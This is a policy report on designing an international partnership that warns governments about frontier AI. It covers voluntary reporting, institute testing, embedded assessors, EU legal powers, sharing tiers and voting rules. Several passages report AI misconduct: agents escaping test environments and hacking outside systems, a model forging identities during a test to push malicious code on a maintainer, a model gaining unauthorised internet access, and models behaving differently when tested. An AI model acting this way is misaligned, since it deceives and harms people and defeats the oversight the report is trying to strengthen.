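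Company reports, voluntary tests and embedded assessors all depend on the developer's consent, so a partnership that uses all three could still lose them all at once. It also needs a source of information that the developer cannot cut off.

### Company reports

The Hiroshima reporting framework is a public, voluntary system in which organisations describe how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. The OECD built it at the G7's request and launched it in February 2025. Early participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu.

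Twenty-five reports were published under the framework in 2025. The OECD revised it in May 2026, and organisations submitted another 31 reports between June and September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. The new version has tick-box answers alongside written ones, which makes companies easier to compare. It is also simpler for small firms and has questions specifically about AI agents.

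The revision was meant to attract organisations that use AI as well as those that build it, so the larger number of reports doesn't mean that governments know more about frontier models. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents, for purposes including customer service, legal research and online marketplaces. One is a micro-enterprise that checks which tools and connections each of its AI products can access.

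In the comparable answers, 20 of those 26 organisations described specific ways to identify risks from agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software an agent can use. A regulator could use this gap to decide what to ask the companies it regulates.

But the reports are a poor source of news about a particular model. A partnership could keep the public framework and also ask frontier developers for a one-page confidential update each month, which would be more useful for this purpose than a long annual report. Each update would cover the company's most capable model in internal use, its next large training run, any serious incidents and any safeguards it had weakened.

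### Testing by national institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model before its release that October.

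In a typical test, the developer gives the institute access to the model, sometimes with safeguards removed so that testers can see what the model is able to do. The institute sends its results to the developer, which decides what to fix and when to release the model. The agreements do not give either institute a veto.

Direct contact between government testers and AI companies can work well when both sides want to fix a problem. In 2025, testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day.

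Other countries do not automatically benefit from these agreements, and the developer may have shared the model on condition that the results are not shared further. The terms can also change without other governments knowing, as the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models shows.

### NAAIMES and its joint tests

NAAIMES is the obvious place for national institutes to pool their results, but so far it has mainly worked on how to test models. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members renamed it and refocused it on the science of measurement and evaluation. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* also announced that Britain would coordinate the network.

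The narrower focus probably makes it easier for the United States to take part. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says American participation aims to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A partnership should not assume that a member with those aims will share everything it learns about American companies.

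The multilingual test examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The network's technical report describes how the institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Both people and an AI model graded the answers.

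The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The AI grader's reliability also varied when the testers compared it with human reviewers. A government that relies on English-language results or automated grading could therefore miss a weakness that affects its own citizens.

The same nine members then tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The tests used open-weight and closed models and tasks from public benchmarks. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains that the main aim was to improve test methods, not to rank models. It points out that testers need to check both an agent's result and how it got there. For example, an agent might book the right flight but send the customer's passport number to a stranger in the process.

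These exercises gave smaller institutes practice and made their methods more compatible. They did not provide early knowledge of frontier AI, since neither required access to an unreleased model. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, is also missing from both lists of participants.

In 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide to good practice, which it discussed with companies and civil society at a meeting in Seoul. The guide, *Best Practice*, covers tests in which software grades a model's answers. It excludes agent tests, attempts to defeat safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. Those are the tests a government would most need if it feared that a model could break into hospital software. Members plan to give particular attention to agents next, according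 to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The members have also not settled how much evaluators should disclose, which AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists as an open question. Canada's institute has since proposed that evaluators explain their purpose and methods as fully as possible but withhold dangerous details, such as test data on biological weapons or techniques for bypassing safeguards. This is a sensible starting point for a partnership, although it leaves open which governments should see the withheld details.

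### Embedded assessors

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access close to that of staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough:

- A model can cause serious harm while the company is using it internally, long before release.
- Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as the model.
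- A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it wants to test models earlier. But a test just before release clearly comes too late to prevent an accident during training.

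In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. It wants evaluators to see that information and publish their conclusions. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

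A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | Work | What the company controls | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments by a team of six | Redaction of non-public information | Conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence |
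| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to undermine human control | Redaction of confidential evidence; confirmation of what staff say | Two reports, including their limitations |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Choice of models, approval of assessors, redaction | A report on released models only |
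| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers | Some findings as the work continues |

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful actions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let METR set its own priorities within the limits of that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to.

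Under an unusual restriction, Apollo Research can publish what an OpenAI employee says in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a monitoring system was off for a weekend and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as essential.

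OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a record of its requests and OpenAI's responses, and every assessor working for a partnership should do the same.

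The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious obstacle for other governments. If Transluce found that such a model could break into hospital software, Transluce could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted report. The published terms don't include a way for Transluce to tell a health ministry.

Critics also doubt that assessors can be independent when the company controls their access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, that it has close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison overstates the assessors' authority, because bank supervisors have legal powers and the bank cannot remove them.

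Gyges wrote in mid-September, before METR published its most critical findings about Anthropic. Those findings weaken the charge that METR is too friendly with Anthropic to criticise it, but not the charge that METR lacks power.

### What METR's assessment of Anthropic revealed to outsiders

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

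METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Governments need this kind of warning because it suggests that they have less time to prepare than past progress would imply.

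METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it could not describe, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore see what kinds of evidence are missing but cannot judge whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly.

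Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about the split. A partnership that wanted to know the split could not have required Anthropic to provide it.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for Anthropic, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. White also praised Anthropic's partnership with the British government and AISI, so a good relationship with a testing institute doesn't give a country's legislators access to the evidence.

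METR's access still helped the public. In August, Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was worded with less certainty and described a true figure above two as plausible. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without someone who could read both versions, nobody outside Anthropic would have known how close the figure was to two.

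When a company redacts a report, a partnership should ask for the right to appoint a few people to read the unredacted version. They would not need to copy it. They could tell members whether the redacted evidence supports the report's conclusion and whether the company redacted more than necessary.

### Legal compulsion

The European Commission can demand information that others have to request. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act lets the Commission:

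- require a developer to provide documents and information
- evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code
- order a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict or recall a model
- fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also requires developers to report some information without being asked. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a threshold of training computation, and the developer may learn this before training ends. Developers of the riskiest models must also report serious incidents without undue delay. METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so the Commission can draw on some of the same expertise as the companies.

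The Act's powers do not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which could include some of the most dangerous work. An American developer could also keep its strongest model out of Europe and use it only internally.

The first investigations may show how broadly the exclusion applies. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. The plans follow incidents in which the companies' AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems. If the developers successfully argue that a test is exempt even when it damages someone else's computers, legislators will need to change the law.

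Other governments cannot use the Commission's powers, but the Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. A partnership could negotiate one such agreement for all its members. The Commission would still have to decide which exchanges were necessary.

Developers' home countries could fill some of the gaps by passing reporting laws modelled on the oil treaty. These laws would help most in the United States, where they could cover models that no European regulator has the right to inspect.

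### Building frontier models jointly

Governments could also learn about frontier AI by building it themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and resources but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Members would pool computing power, researchers and data, and each would be guaranteed access to the resulting models.

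The Blueprint's estimates show how quickly the cost could rise.

| Year | One leading training run | One leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

Each training figure covers a single run and excludes researchers' pay. A leading company may carry out several runs a year, so these figures are not annual budgets. The Blueprint extrapolates its estimates from past growth of 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters, and warns that this method has significant limitations. It also cites a forecast by Amodei that runs would cost $5–10 billion by 2026, several times its own estimate for that year.

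It argues that the partnership is feasible partly because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The partnership could approach all 87, but many already have well-paid jobs in American laboratories and might not join.

Computing power is harder to find. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the clusters the Blueprint counts, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. The Blueprint responds that DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier while spending less, and that Europe plans five sites with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. But American companies sell most of the chips, so the US government could slow the project. If METR is right about Anthropic, the partnership would also be trying to catch up with developers that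 are now improving faster, largely because they already have strong models to help them.

Another objection is that a jointly owned laboratory would add a competitor to a race that many governments want to slow. Its members would have to oversee a model in which they had invested billions, and private developers might refuse to share information with a rival. The Blueprint predicts that a commitment to responsible development would attract researchers and encourage better practice elsewhere. It may, but governments have sometimes protected expensive national projects from criticism.

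The proposal should be judged mainly on its own aims, sovereignty and economic strength. It is an expensive way to get early warnings, because building one model reveals little about incidents inside other companies. Fifty testers at $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, so the cost of the Blueprint's 2028 training run would cover their salaries for 660 years. Smaller shared research projects could still be worthwhile, since people who have trained a large model know better what to ask a developer.

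### How to pool what one member learns

Most members will never have their own assessors at every leading developer and will depend on what another government or an independent evaluator can pass on. The contracts that provide access should therefore also permit limited sharing with the partnership. If a contract does not cover sharing, the evaluator may have to ask the developer for permission during an emergency.

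Computer security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains. The sender labels information red, amber, green or clear to show how far the recipient may share it. An AI partnership could adapt the protocol into four tiers.

| Tier | Who may see it | What it would contain in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The test method, the general finding once it is safe to publish, and a note on what is missing |
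| Members | Named officials in every member government | The software at risk, the severity and the protective steps to take |
| Restricted | Cleared testers and the teams repairing the software | Technical details of the flaw |
| Source only | The original evaluator and the developer | Full transcripts, attack methods and access to the model |

The evaluator should write the members' summary at the same time as the confidential report. If staff wait for lawyers to cut down a 100-page document, members may not get a warning until after an attack. It would help to use a fixed form with space for the finding, the evaluator's confidence in it, the action required and the number of important redactions.

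METR has shown that one evaluator can pool findings from several rival companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one covering all four. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. METR also stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. A partnership could commission a similar exercise twice a year and add a version for members that contained more than the public one.

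Secondments would teach skills that documents cannot. A tester from Kenya's institute could spend a year at AISI, work under British secrecy rules and return able to run the same tests at home, without taking the developer's secrets back. Developers may want to approve secondees, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff, so the agreement should let them object to a particular person's conflict of interest but not to a whole nationality.

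Members can also share tests without sharing models. Japan's institute could write questions about software that Japanese hospitals use, and an institute with access to an unreleased model could run them and return only the scores. The developer would not have to give another government access, and Japan would get results specific to its own hospitals. The institute running the test should keep the questions from the developer where possible, because a company that trained on them could raise the score without making the model safer.

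Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists need to see the evidence to tell good evaluators from lenient ones. She also says that private sharing between developers has proved very difficult, and that they mostly learn about each other's safety methods from published work. A partnership should therefore avoid keeping too much in the confidential tiers. It should have to justify secrecy for each document and review that secrecy after a fixed period, perhaps six months.

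### Why members may refuse to share

Developers most often object to sharing information across the partnership because they want to protect trade secrets. A developer may trust AISI with details of a new training method but not a government that owns shares in a competitor. Even a short statement that a method works could help rivals decide where to spend their money. The partnership can reduce this problem by sharing training methods only when they are needed to explain a risk.

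National security is harder to negotiate. A government that learns that a model can find software flaws may want its intelligence agencies to exploit those flaws before anyone repairs them. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret. A home government may also fear that a member will use a test report to build a weapon, or that the report will reach a hostile state.

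Weak security gives every partner a reason to hesitate over direct access to frontier models. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its paid access to public models in March, and in May probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Testing itself can also go wrong. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during an AISI test to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Any institute that wants access to unreleased models should first let outside specialists attack its systems and check that a model under test cannot reach the internet without permission.

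Some members may refuse because they expect to give more than they receive. Britain and the United States have the most to lose from a leak and would supply many of the findings. Other members can offer what those two countries lack, such as tests in other languages, local hospitals' reports of harm, and the Commission's legal powers.

The partnership should let members refuse to share information, but require them to record the reason and say whether other governments need to act. A government could then withhold the model's name and the details of the flaw, but still tell every health ministry which hospital software to update by Friday.

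## Choose the member governments and the decision rules

Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, so the choice of members largely determines which companies a partnership can reach through a home government. The decision rules determine whether members can act in time on what they learn. Founders should settle the two together, because a rule that suits nine like-minded governments may fail if one member has a leading developer to protect.

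### A coalition led by the United States

At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains on 17 June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Canada supported the idea but that nobody made binding commitments. According to ICTbusiness' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*, Amodei wanted the coalition to cover structured access to frontier models, trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, and joint responses to risks in cybersecurity, bioterrorism and intelligence.

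At the same lunch, President Trump and senior officials discussed a US-led effort to coordinate standards, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). If the United States joined, a partnership would include the government with the most legal power over leading developers.

But members would also depend on US government decisions. Quartz (2026) reports that US export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models took effect five days before the lunch, and that Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide. A foreign institute could have lost access halfway through testing them. Before accepting American leadership, other governments should ask for a written exemption that lets their evaluations continue when export controls change.

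In July, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a US-led forum that would set AI standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Access to the best models would be a strong reason to join. Losing that access would be a serious threat, so the forum would need an independent way to settle disputes about who had broken the rules. All three executives run companies that such a body would oversee, and they may prefer one powerful home government to dozens of foreign regulators.

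### A body that includes both the United States and China

OpenAI had suggested a wider membership in May. Hours before Trump met President Xi Jinping, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI would support a US-led body that included China, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) lists the body's likely work as setting safety benchmarks, sharing information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinating policy on high-risk uses.

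Such a body would include the home governments of nearly all the leading AI developers. If a model escaped from a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, the US and Chinese governments, which are best placed to respond, would already have a way to reach each other.

In Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*, Lehane compares the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has China as a member. The comparison supports including China, but not American leadership, since a board of 35 states governs that agency. China would have little reason to accept a junior place when it hosts an organisation of its own, and the United States would hesitate to send test results to a government whose companies it denies advanced chips. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that relations were getting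 worse. OpenAI's language had changed by mid-July, when Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that American safety laws were advancing "a democratic vision for AI", a phrase that would be awkward for a body that includes China.

A narrower arrangement is more plausible. The two governments could exchange warnings about escaped models and attacks without sharing test reports or agreeing on standards.

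### A group of middle powers

Middle powers are countries that have significant resources but cannot match the United States or China alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that they can preserve meaningful technological choice if they work together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help organise them.

Governments other than the United States and China have only a small share of frontier AI, but they have other strengths. Britain, Japan, Singapore and others have AI testing institutes. The EU would add the European Commission's powers under the AI Act, and a Dutch company, ASML, makes machines that the most advanced chip factories depend on. These governments could start a partnership without permission from Washington or Beijing.

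They lack legal power over models that a company uses only at home. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, probably has better access to American models than any other foreign tester, but that access depends on the companies' consent. Britain could put that access at risk by leading a group that demands more from those companies.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's organisation, WAICO, already has a treaty and is open to any state. By 9 November it had 38 founding members, one more than at the end of July, and China had become the first to ratify the treaty, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Its Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

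The organisation's priorities are training people in developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and supporting the UN. They do not include testing, warnings or inspections. Legal scholars writing on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, had proposed a stronger body with authority to harmonise safety standards. China supports some safety work in principle. The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference in July called for early warning, emergency response and international crisis management, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). But China has so far not made these tasks a priority for its organisation.

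In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, drafted before the treaty was signed, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared China's organisation with 14 other AI governance bodies and texts. They scored how much each emphasised seven principles, then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety. China's organisation scored +2, while GPAI and the network of AI safety institutes each scored −1. Bodies that admit only countries with shared values tended to emphasise rights and safety, while those open to every state tended to put more weight on development.

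The researchers compared only fifteen cases from a field of more than a hundred, and they scored the Chinese proposal from a founding statement, which is usually broader than a negotiated treaty. Their comparison still suggests why a safety partnership may struggle to attract poorer countries, which could see it as bringing inspections but no benefits. Free testing tools and training would give them a better reason to join.

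A government can be a member without having chosen a side. A commentary from Ludovika, a Hungarian university, argues that Ethiopia and Kenya had little choice but to sign because of Chinese infrastructure lending. Yet Kenya also took part in NAAIMES' joint tests and, like South Africa and Kazakhstan, signed the Call for Control led by Norway and Finland. Senegal, Brazil and Serbia belong to both GPAI and the Chinese organisation. A new partnership should let governments keep these memberships, since it may need a member that can pass warnings between the two sides.

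### Start small, then widen

| Option | What it gains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US-led coalition | Legal power over most leading developers; American chips and testers | Chinese developers; protection when Washington changes its policy |
| US-led body with China | The home governments of nearly all leading developers | The trust needed to share test results |
| Middle powers | Freedom to start now; EU powers; several testing institutes | Legal power over models used only in the United States or China |
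| World AI Cooperation Organization | China; members across Asia, Africa and Latin America | The United States; a priority task in frontier safety |

The middle powers' option is the best starting point for governments that cannot wait for the United States and China to agree, as long as the founders allow both to join later. The partnership could have a small group that sees restricted test results and a much larger group that receives warnings. The United States could join the small group whenever it accepted the duty to share, and China could join the larger group without seeing how a test works.

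The Financial Action Task Force grew in a similar way. Its small membership kept negotiations simple until the attacks of September 2001 made wider cooperation necessary, according to Lawfare. Russia was on the Task Force's blacklist in 2002 and became a full member in 2003. In 2005 the UN Security Council urged every state to follow the Task Force's standards.

That precedent has limits. The Task Force could threaten countries with losing access to financial markets that the United States controlled, and middle powers can't make as strong a threat. Membership can also shrink, as it did when the Task Force suspended Russia in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine. A small, informal group is also not always the better choice. *Back to Basics* (Daugirdas and Linos, 2023) defends traditional international organisations against the "coalitions of the willing" and flexible networks that policymakers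 promoted in the early 2000s as faster alternatives. Staff, fixed procedures and a duty to include everyone can help in an emergency, even if they seem like a burden beforehand.

### What consensus costs

Every extra member makes consensus harder to reach. If each member independently had a 95 percent chance of accepting a proposal, GPAI's 47 members would all accept about 9 percent of the time. Nine members, the number that took part in NAAIMES' joint tests, would all accept about 63 percent of the time. For GPAI to adopt half of its proposals, each member would have to accept 98.5 percent of them.

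Governments do not decide independently, because allies consult each other and the same feature of a proposal may worry many of them at once. The next table keeps the average chance of acceptance at 95 percent but changes how members' decisions are related.

| How members decide | All 47 accept | All nine accept |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 9% | 63% |
| The EU and its member countries always agree with each other | 29% | 66% |
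| Everyone accepts half of the proposals; each member has a 90% chance of accepting each of the others | 50% | 69% |
| All members always agree | 95% | 95% |

The second row matters for GPAI because the EU and 23 of its countries make up 24 of the 47 members. If they act as one, the partnership has only 24 separate decision-makers.

The third row is probably the most realistic, but its average is misleading. Half of all proposals pass, and nearly all of those are easy. A group of 47 would adopt fewer than 1 percent of the difficult proposals, compared with 39 percent for a group of nine. A partnership could therefore regularly agree on reports and still be unable to agree on a warning that would embarrass someone.

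A small group is no more likely to agree than a large one when one member is certain to object. If a proposal criticises an American developer that the United States wants to protect, the United States can block it in a group of three as easily as in a group of 47. For decisions about particular companies, founders should worry less about the number of members than about whether a company's home government can block the decision.

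Consensus also takes time. Members of the World Trade Organization began negotiating limits on fishing subsidies in 2001 and adopted an agreement by consensus in June 2022, as Atieno describes in *WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies Enters into Force*. It took effect more than three years later, on 15 September 2025, according to MercoPress' *WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies enters into force; strong support for multilateralism* (2025). That later delay arose because two-thirds of the members first had to accept the agreement formally, so replacing consensus with a vote will not remove every delay.

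### Other ways to decide

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* sets out the main choices: whether votes are equal or weighted, how large a majority a proposal needs, and whether some members have permanent seats or a separate chamber. An AI partnership has four practical alternatives to consensus and can use different ones for different decisions.

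**Qualified majority.** In a body of 47, a two-thirds rule requires 32 votes, so 16 members can block a proposal. If each member independently had a 70 percent chance of accepting, a proposal would pass about two times in three under this rule, but almost never under consensus. A simple majority would be a poor choice for GPAI, because the EU and its member countries could form one alone.

A partnership's rules should trigger a vote automatically, for example when a proposal has been open for 14 days, because members may not call a vote even when they have the right to. The World Trade Organization's rules provide for a majority vote when consensus fails, with one vote for each member, as EUbusiness explains, but its members almost never hold one. With an automatic trigger, no single government has to break with custom by calling a vote.

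A majority also cannot make an outvoted government cooperate. If 32 members vote to examine a model and the developer's home government is among the 15 that do not, the examination may never happen. Majority voting works best when members can carry out the decision without the dissenters.

**Weighted votes.** The International Energy Agency gives extra votes to countries that consume more oil. If a G7 partnership on AI allocated votes by computing power, the United States would have about 93 percent of them, based on the figures Abecassis and colleagues collected on large clusters. A better formula would give every member a basic vote, plus extra votes for the testers, secure laboratories or emergency staff it contributes. If a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, no member should hold more than a quarter of them, because a larger share would bring it close to having a veto.

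**Opt-outs.** An opt-out lets a member that dislikes a decision stay out of it while the others go ahead. Britain, Germany and Hungary did this at the World Health Organization (WHO) when they declined to join the consensus on a resolution about transparency, according to KEI (2024), a group that campaigns on access to medicines. Opt-outs suit test standards, because eight countries can use a method that a ninth rejects, but not a duty to report incidents, because governments with incidents to report are the most likely to opt out. The partnership should publish each opt-out with the reason for it, and ask the member each year to reconsider.

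**Delegation to a director.** Members can agree in advance on what counts as an emergency and let the head of the secretariat decide when one has begun. Members then can't veto the decision, but the director may still delay it. For example, WHO's Director-General can declare an international health emergency after consulting a committee of experts, without a vote by member states. In January 2020, the committee was divided over the new coronavirus, and the Director-General waited a week before declaring an emergency. In July 2022, the Director-General declared one over mpox even though a majority of the committee was opposed.

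| Decision | Suggested rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send a warning | The director | A delay usually costs more than a false alarm |
| Pass on a restricted test report | Consent of whoever supplied it | Suppliers would otherwise stop sharing |
| Adopt a test standard | Two-thirds majority with published opt-outs | Members can use it without the dissenters |
| Admit a country to the warning network | Two-thirds majority | One rival should not be able to keep a country out |
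| Extend an emergency measure | Majority, without the home government of the developer concerned | The member with the most to protect should not decide |

### One incident under three designs

OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The incident is a good test of decision rules because other developers might have had the same weakness, and the pause lasted only 11 days.

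The comparison below rests on some assumptions:

- OpenAI tells one government testing institute about the incident on 20 September. This is invented, and so are all the later steps.
- The question for the partnership is whether to warn its members and ask other developers to check their own research models. It does not have to decide whether to stop the training, because OpenAI has already done that.
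- No secrecy law or export control prevents the institute from passing on a short summary.

**GPAI's rules.** The institute has no obligation to tell GPAI. Even if it did, and the Secretariat sent a paper to all 47 members the same day, the Plenary could not meet until 11 October, because members must have documents three weeks before a meeting. That is ten days after OpenAI resumed training. The Steering Group might meet sooner, but it has no power to decide.

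The Plenary can also decide in writing, and GPAI's rules set no minimum time for this. A two-day deadline, like the one for the OECD merger, would produce a decision on 22 September, but only if all 47 members stayed silent. Officials had discussed the merger for months before ministers received the text, but they would be reading about a secret incident for the first time. A cautious ministry might object just to gain time.

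GPAI's quickest option may be to hold a meeting without making a decision. The Secretariat can organise a workshop or round table that fits the work programme, and it only has to inform the Plenary. It could probably call one within days. Officials would learn about the incident and could then act on it in their own countries.

In **a network such as NAAIMES**, the institute that hears from OpenAI can brief its own government immediately. If that institute is Britain's, the British government could warn its agencies and developers on 21 September without asking any other country. If OpenAI then takes three days to approve a summary for the other institutes, they receive it on 24 September. Each government decides for itself what to do, so Japan might act that afternoon and Kenya the following week. Countries outside the network might hear nothing. Members don't have to wait for a joint decision,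 but nobody is responsible for making sure that they all act.

**A body with delegated emergency powers.** No such body exists, but suppose one has contracts that require developers to report a serious loss of control within 24 hours. Its duty desk therefore hears from OpenAI by 21 September. The director consults two specialists and sends a warning to a named official in every member government on 22 September. It includes a request for other developers to say within 48 hours whether their research models could reach the internet in the same way. Members can cancel the warning by majority vote, and it expires on 29 September unless they extend it. When OpenAI resumes training on 1 October, the director may ask what has changed but cannot stop the work.

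| | GPAI's rules | Network such as NAAIMES | Body with emergency powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns first | Whichever institute OpenAI tells | The same institute | The duty desk |
| When all members know | 20 September, if the institute volunteers the information | 24 September, if OpenAI agrees | 22 September |
| Who decides | All 47 members | Each government separately | The director |
| Earliest joint decision | 22 September in writing; 11 October at a meeting | None | 22 September |
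| What could stop it | One objection | OpenAI refuses to share the summary | OpenAI breaks or leaves its contract |

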